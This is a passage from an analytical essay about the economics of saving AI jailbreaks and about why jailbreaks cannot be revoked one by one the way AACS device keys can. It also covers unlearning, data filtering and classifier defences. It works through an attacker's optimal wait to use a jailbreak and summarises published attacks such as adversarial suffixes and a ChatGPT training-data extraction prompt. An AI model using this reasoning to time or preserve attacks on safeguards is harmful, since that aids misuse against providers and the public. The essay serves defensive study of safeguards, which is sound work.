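The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak survives, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Waiting longer raises the second at a proportional rate of 1/(*τ* + Δ) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of (ln 2)/*h*, or about 0.69/*h*. The attacker should wait until the two rates are equal, at Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*. If that number is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

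The essay sets *τ* to 4.3 months, based on METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. For models released since 2023, that length has doubled every 131 days. With this value of *τ*, an attacker gains by waiting only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
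|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 78% | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The gain is small unless the half-life is well above three months. With a half-life of six months, waiting offers an expected gain of about 22% but carries a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal who needs money this month, or who dislikes risk, would use the jailbreak now.

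The result also depends on how value grows with capability, as the essay acknowledges. If value doubled each time capability did, an attacker would do best to use the break immediately when the half-life was below 4.3 months and to wait indefinitely when it was above, because every further month of waiting would then be worth it. If a model is already good enough for what the attacker wants to do, there is no reason to wait, because a better one adds little.

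The capability trend is the better-known half of the calculation. METR's uncertainty range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a threshold half-life of about 2.4 to 3.7 months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But METR's tasks test research and software skills, and a doubling on those tasks does not necessarily double what a fraudster or a weapon-maker can do.

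### How long an unused jailbreak lasts

Nobody has published a measured half-life for secret jailbreaks. The measurements from 2023 and 2024 mostly cover published prompts, some of which worked for many months. A secret jailbreak has an advantage because the provider has never seen it. But to be worth saving, it must also work on future models, which is harder than continuing to work on an old snapshot.

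The essay compares jailbreaks with software exploits, for which it cites a median survival of about five years. For a half-life of five years, the formula gives a wait of nearly seven years. Jailbreaks are unlikely to last that long. A software flaw can remain in unchanged code for years, whereas Anthropic released two new versions in the five months after Fable 5. A jailbreak with a half-life of six months would have had only slightly better than an even chance of surviving both.

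Rivals shorten the half-life further. If one other person is looking for the same jailbreak and would reveal it with a half-life of twelve months, the attacker's best wait is 13 months. With three such people working independently, the half-life falls to four months and the best wait to about six weeks. With five, the half-life is 2.4 months and the attacker should not wait at all. The provider may be one of the searchers, and once it finds and repairs a jailbreak, nobody else can save it for later.

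*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that AI is removing much of the protection that well-timed disclosure of software flaws used to provide. Defenders keep a head start only while they have the newest model and their adversaries are a generation behind. A model provider has this head start on jailbreaks before every release. If it uses the new model to search for jailbreaks then, it may bring the half-life of unused ones below the three-month threshold. Attackers would then have reason to use their jailbreaks on today's weaker models, where jailbreaks can do less damage and the provider has a chance to see them.

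### People who don't wait

Both models leave out motives that were common in practice. The Doom9 member who found the processing key posted it without waiting for a release window. Many jailbreakers publish for recognition, which goes to whoever is first. Others want a bounty, and some want the problem fixed. All of them risk somebody else reporting the break if they hold it back.

The essay also assumes that the attacker will only ever have one jailbreak. That makes sense when jailbreaks are very hard to find, but an attacker has no reason to save one that costs $58 to replace, as FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5. An attacker also has no reason to save a jailbreak if the provider is slow to patch the ones it sees, because the same jailbreak can be used now and still work on the next model. Hoarding makes most sense against the best-defended models, where a jailbreak is expensive to find and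 the provider is likely to patch it once it is used.

Many attackers don't look for new breaks while old ones still work. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures from ordinary cyberattacks, found that mass attackers don't adopt a new attack until they expect it to earn them more than the ones they already use. They update their tools slowly and choose easy targets. If people who misuse AI models behave the same way, the jailbreaks a provider sees most often will be the easiest ones that still work, even if nobody is holding new ones back.

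### Reading a safeguard test

A test built from public techniques measures only how well a model resists attacks that people have chosen to reveal. FAR.AI's tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have this limit because they used mostly public techniques, which would not include a better method that a group had kept to itself.

Bounties have a similar gap, because someone who expects to earn more by using a jailbreak than by reporting it, or a government that wants one for spying, has no reason to apply. Tests in which experts develop their own attacks, such as the AI Security Institute's, are less exposed to this problem because the testers want to find and report the best attack they can. They can still miss methods that need skills the testers don't have. The essay suggests that some people with those skills, such as experienced hackers, haven't started jailbreaking yet because current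 models are too weak to be useful to them.

The essay says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Providers could look for evidence by taking strong jailbreaks that appear soon after a more capable model launches and testing them on the models they served six months or a year earlier. If a jailbreak works on those too, somebody could have found it then and saved it. One such case proves little, since the finder may only just have started looking. If strong jailbreaks that also worked on older models regularly appeared just after major launches, and rarely at other times, stockpiling would be a more likely explanation.

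## Why a model's behaviour cannot be revoked item by item

Once AACS LA knows which device keys have leaked, it can stop them from decrypting any future disc. A provider that learns of a jailbreak has no equivalent step. It can block the published text, retrain a classifier or suspend the people who used it, but a different version of the jailbreak may still work.

### What revocation needs

AACS LA can revoke a key because it issued every key and so has a finite list of everything that grants access. It can encrypt new discs so that a given key on that list cannot decrypt them. The subset-difference tree lets it do this without affecting any player that doesn't share the revoked keys.

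| Condition | AACS device keys | Jailbreaks | User accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can list everything that grants access | Yes, AACS LA issued every key | No, anyone can write a new one | Yes, the provider opened every account |
| The owner can shut out one entry for certain | Yes, on new discs | No, a safeguard has to recognise each version | Yes, immediately |
| Nobody else loses access | Yes, unless players share the keys | Often not, because harmless requests can look similar | Yes |

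A list of jailbreaks could never be complete, partly because there are too many possible texts. There are also far too many possible AACS keys to list, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, since each key is 16 bytes long. But almost none of them work, and AACS LA has to keep track only of those it issued.

By contrast, a jailbreak can be reworded in many ways and still work. Suppose its text has 20 places where the writer could choose between two equally good words. That gives 2²⁰ versions, or just over a million. If only one in a hundred gets past the safeguards, an attacker still has more than 10,000 to choose from.

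A revoked player fails because a new disc contains no copy of the media key that the player can decrypt, so nothing on the disc has to identify the player as hostile. By contrast, a model that receives a jailbreak still has the knowledge it needs to answer, and whether it answers depends on its training and the classifiers around it. These defences may catch one version of the jailbreak and miss the next.

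A block may also affect people with good reasons to ask. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons. An ordinary model stores knowledge of both in the same parameters as its grammar and arithmetic, so a provider can't delete one dangerous answer the way it could delete a file.

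### The HDCP master key

Copy protection systems can also lose the ability to revoke devices. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video sent by cable from a player to a television. Each device has 40 secret keys and a public identifier. New discs list the identifiers of compromised devices, and a player won't send protected video to a device on the list.

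An identifier has 40 binary digits, 20 of which are ones. When two devices connect, they exchange identifiers. Each device then uses the other's identifier to select some of its own secret keys and adds them up. Both get the same total, which they use to encrypt the video.

The totals match because every device's keys come from one secret table, the master key. If the table is a symmetric matrix *M* and the devices have identifiers *a* and *b*, their secret keys are *Ma* and *Mb*. The first device calculates *b*ᵀ*Ma* and the second calculates *a*ᵀ*Mb*, which are equal because *M* is symmetric.

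The calculation uses only addition and multiplication, so each device's keys form a set of simultaneous equations about the table. Cryptographers pointed out in 2001 that someone with the keys of about 40 devices could solve the equations. In September 2010 somebody published the master key, and Intel confirmed two days later that it was genuine. Researchers then showed they could recover it from the keys of 41 monitors.

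Anyone with the master key can calculate valid secret keys for any identifier. There are about 138 billion identifiers with 20 ones, so the maker of an unlicensed device can switch to a new one whenever the licensing body revokes the old one. Revoking every identifier an attacker might use would also shut out every honest owner's television.

The lasting repair was to replace the scheme with HDCP 2, which the licensing body had begun to introduce in 2008. HDCP 2 uses standard ciphers, and a later revision lets a film's owner forbid its transmission to devices that have only the older versions. The replacement did not restore revocation in equipment that people already owned. The harm was probably small, since people who wanted to copy a film could already decrypt the disc.

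A jailbreak technique is more like the HDCP master key than a leaked device key, because people can use it to make new jailbreaks when the old ones stop working. Unlike the master key, which always produces valid keys, a technique often produces prompts that fail. But a provider that blocks only the published prompts is in much the same position as a licensing body that revokes HDCP identifiers one at a time.

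### Patching an exploit without fixing the weakness

In an early demonstration, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote software that generates adversarial texts, which make a model more likely to comply with a forbidden request. They developed the texts on models that anyone can download and found that many also worked on commercial models. In a test with 388 harmful requests, at least one text succeeded for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5 and for nearly half on GPT-4.

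Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They wrote on their project page that some of the exact strings would therefore probably stop working. They thought it unclear whether providers could ever fully fix the underlying weakness, because the software could produce a "virtually unlimited number" of new strings. Researchers had already spent ten years on a similar problem in image recognition without finding a satisfactory solution.

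An unlimited supply of texts may still contain only a limited number of working jailbreaks. *All in How You Ask for It* argues that only a limited number of such texts will carry over from one model to another, and that many are unreadable and so easy to detect. Zou and colleagues also found that their texts rarely worked on Claude 2, the newest Anthropic model they tested. They suspected that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target because one of the models they used to develop the texts was trained on its output.

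Detecting unreadable text does not stop jailbreaks written in ordinary language. According to *All in How You Ask for It*, newly generated prompts in plain English kept working across the GPT-3.5 updates that weakened hand-written ones.

A privacy problem in ChatGPT shows the difference between blocking a prompt and removing a weakness. Language models memorise some of their training text. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, seemed to reveal almost none of it, apparently because OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT output memorised text about 150 times as often.

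For about $200, researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages of a model's training data. They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that matched, word for word, text in nine terabytes of public datasets. They estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as much. Some of the output contained real people's contact details.

Nasr and colleagues first noticed the behaviour on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August. They published on 28 November, after a standard 90-day embargo that gave OpenAI time to make a repair. The AACS licence also allowed 90 days, but there AACS LA held back the repair itself so that player makers could prepare. The prompt was not entirely secret during the embargo, because other people had come across the underlying behaviour by early August, although they did not realise that the output was training data.

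By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had blocked the prompt in ChatGPT. 404 Media tried to reproduce the result and got a refusal, as it reported in *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. OpenAI therefore patched the problem within about 90 days of receiving the report, though the exact date isn't public.

The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* argues that the problem was not solved. It distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, which is a particular attack that uses the flaw. Its example is a website that lets visitors' text reach its database as commands. A filter that rejects one dangerous command stops one exploit, but the flaw remains, so an attacker can look for another command that works.

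ChatGPT had memorised training data, and a prompt could make it stop behaving like an assistant. A filter for the published prompt would have fixed neither vulnerability. According to the post, other exploits might look nothing like the first, so the filter might not catch them.

The distinction between an exploit and a vulnerability also applies to AACS. WinDVD's leaked device key was an exploit, and the vulnerability was that a program on the owner's computer had to hold such a key. Revoking the key left that vulnerability in place, but AACS LA did not have to block reworded versions of the key, as a developer must with a jailbreak prompt.

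### Removing the knowledge

No prompt can get instructions for making a weapon out of a model that lacks the knowledge to produce them. Researchers have therefore tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, a process they call unlearning. If unlearning succeeded, it would fix the vulnerability, at least for questions that depend on the removed knowledge.

Most methods adjust the parameters of the finished model. One of the best known, RMU, trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal numbers. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with eight other such methods and one of their own, REX. They measured hazardous biology knowledge with a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. They then trained each model further on ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences, and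 tested it again.

REX works on models that divide much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Add eight new experts to each such layer, copied from those that the model uses most distinctively for hazardous text.
2. Train the new experts only on hazardous text and the original ones only on general text, so that the hazardous knowledge collects in the new experts and fades from the others.
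3. Delete the new experts, then use a light round of RMU to remove some of what remains.

| Model | Original score | RMU, before further training | RMU, after | REX, before further training | REX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, since training that left out the life sciences brought nearly all of it back. REX did much better, although Intern-S2 still regained almost half of what it had lost. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from one model instead barely changed its biology score, so REX had concentrated much of the knowledge in the new experts.

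This comparison favours REX because the researchers put the removable experts back for the further training and deleted them again afterwards. Any hazardous knowledge the model picked up or recovered could therefore collect in the experts they were about to delete. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the removable experts, so the figures don't show how well that version would resist further training.

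Removing hazardous biology also lowered the models' scores in neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions on a general knowledge test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in scores. The developer can keep the full version for authorised users, such as professionals who can prove their need, and publish the reduced one, but a student using the public version still loses some ordinary biology.

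Another approach is to separate the knowledge during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that assigns chosen parameters to one subject, so that the developer can erase them later. *Beyond Data Filtering* compares this with leaving out documents about biology, and tests both a narrow filter and a wider one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science, which shows how hard it is to say where a dangerous subject ends.

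Roland and colleagues' system, GRAM, comes closest to a revocable capability. For each sensitive subject, it adds a small module to every layer of the model and trains those modules on text about the subject. The provider can then switch them on or off for different users without retraining. In the main test, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The four sets of modules can be combined in 16 ways, and they worked well together even though the researchers had never trained the model with all four active.

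A model keeps some ability on a topic after the module for it is switched off. Roland and colleagues measure what remains by comparing the model with an ordinary one at different stages of training. In a test on children's stories, a model with one topic switched off did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through its training. A model that had never seen the topic scored about the same, at 65%, because stories on other topics had taught it most of what it needed. The gap between retained and removed topics was wider in larger models.

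The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. They also accept that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate.

Even if GRAM worked perfectly, it could only revoke a whole subject. A provider that learned of a jailbreak for one virology question could turn off virology for the public, but not that question alone.

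Some image classifiers do allow item-by-item deletion. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that keeps information specific to each training image in a separate memory, under its own key. The classifier looks up the most similar images in this memory when it labels a new one. To forget an image, the owner deletes its entry and doesn't have to change the model's parameters.

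The design by Laguna and colleagues has all three features of revocation: a finite list, a way to remove one entry, and little effect on the others. But its entries are training images, whereas the instructions that a jailbreak obtains may combine facts from thousands of documents with general reasoning, so there would be no single entry to delete. Laguna and colleagues also say that their design encourages the separation but does not formally guarantee it.

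Most unlearning methods need a set of examples to forget, and nobody can list every harmful request. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead lists what the model should keep and makes it forget everything else, much as AACS LA gives the media key only to approved groups of players. This might suit a model with a narrow job, such as answering questions about a company's products, but a general assistant would need an enormous list of permitted knowledge.

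### What a provider can block or revoke

A provider may not need to revoke individual jailbreaks if its classifiers can block whole classes of them. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifiers largely did this, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Zou and colleagues warned in 2023 that detectors in image recognition had always failed against determined attackers. The newer results suggest that detectors for language models can do considerably better, at least against techniques already public.

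Unlike key revocation, retraining a classifier may stop an attack that someone is saving for later. Revoking WinDVD's keys did not affect the key that SlySoft held in reserve. However, a retrained classifier sometimes blocks harmless requests, and the provider can't be sure that it covers the whole class of jailbreaks.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It expected people to keep finding minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It said that it and its safety partners aimed to find and fix the major ones before criminals could use them.

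Providers can also revoke accounts one by one, but this works well only if a suspended user can't easily open another. HDCP revocation has the same weakness, because the maker of a revoked device can switch to a new identifier.

Vetting users makes revoked access harder to replace. If an organisation approved for Mythos 5 misuses the model, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and the organisation can't simply sign up again. An attacker could still steal an approved user's login, and the provider would then have to notice the theft, much as AACS LA has to discover which player a leaked key came from.

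*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, distinguishes controls on a model's general functions from controls on its cyber capabilities. The general controls are easier to put in place, but *Asymmetry by Design* warns that they are cruder and can have unwanted side effects. Controls on cyber capabilities interfere less with other uses, though some need more research. GRAM's modules would be controls of this second kind, since a provider could withdraw a customer's access to the cybersecurity module and leave the rest of the model available to them.

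A provider can revoke access only on grounds it can check, so an order about users' nationality led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone.

### What repairs don't reach

A repair to a hosted model can reach every user at once, whereas a new Media Key Block doesn't stop revoked keys from decrypting old discs. In both cases, though, there are some things the fix can't reach.

| What remains exposed | AACS | AI models |
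|---|---|---|
| Copies that people already have | Discs already sold | Open-weight models already downloaded |
| Old versions still on offer | New pressings with an old MKB | Older snapshots and versions hosted elsewhere |
| What people have already obtained | Decrypted films | Answers already given |

The repair to ChatGPT in 2023 may have missed one hosted version. Around the time Nasr and colleagues published, The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported tests of the prompt on several services. GPT-4 blocked it, and a version of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's service revealed no text. A version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud still reacted to it and produced seemingly random text. The tester could not confirm that this was training data, so the repair may have worked better than it appeared to. But the same prompt produced different behaviour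 depending on which company ran the model.

Snapshots and cloud versions are still easier to deal with than old discs because the provider can repair or stop serving them, though customers who depend on a particular snapshot may object.

After a model is patched, users can still keep and share any harmful replies they saved, just as someone who has decrypted a film can share the copy. Whoever extracted personal details from ChatGPT in 2023 kept them. How much this matters depends on the task. A single set of instructions may be all an attacker needs for one purpose, but a long computer intrusion may require a model's help at every stage, so a patch partway through could stop it.

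Open-weight models, like discs already sold, cannot be repaired after release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that after a release "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback". The paper also reports that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training were consistently enough to undo existing safeguards.

"Deep Ignorance" reports an attempt to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering documents about hazardous biology out of their training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much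 as the other safeguards in the comparison could withstand.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. A different safeguard helped with this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a gap in the filter after releasing a model can fix it only in the next one.

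Methods for making unlearning last in a finished open-weight model have also improved. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports progress against retraining meant to recover the removed knowledge, but its tests did not cover jailbreaks, or compression of the model's parameters, which can also bring knowledge back. The paper warns developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

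The spread of open-weight models also limits how long a repair to a hosted model remains useful. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, an attacker blocked by a new classifier on a leading closed model may be able to get similar help from a downloaded model within a year, unless the downloaded model's developer has kept the dangerous knowledge out of it.
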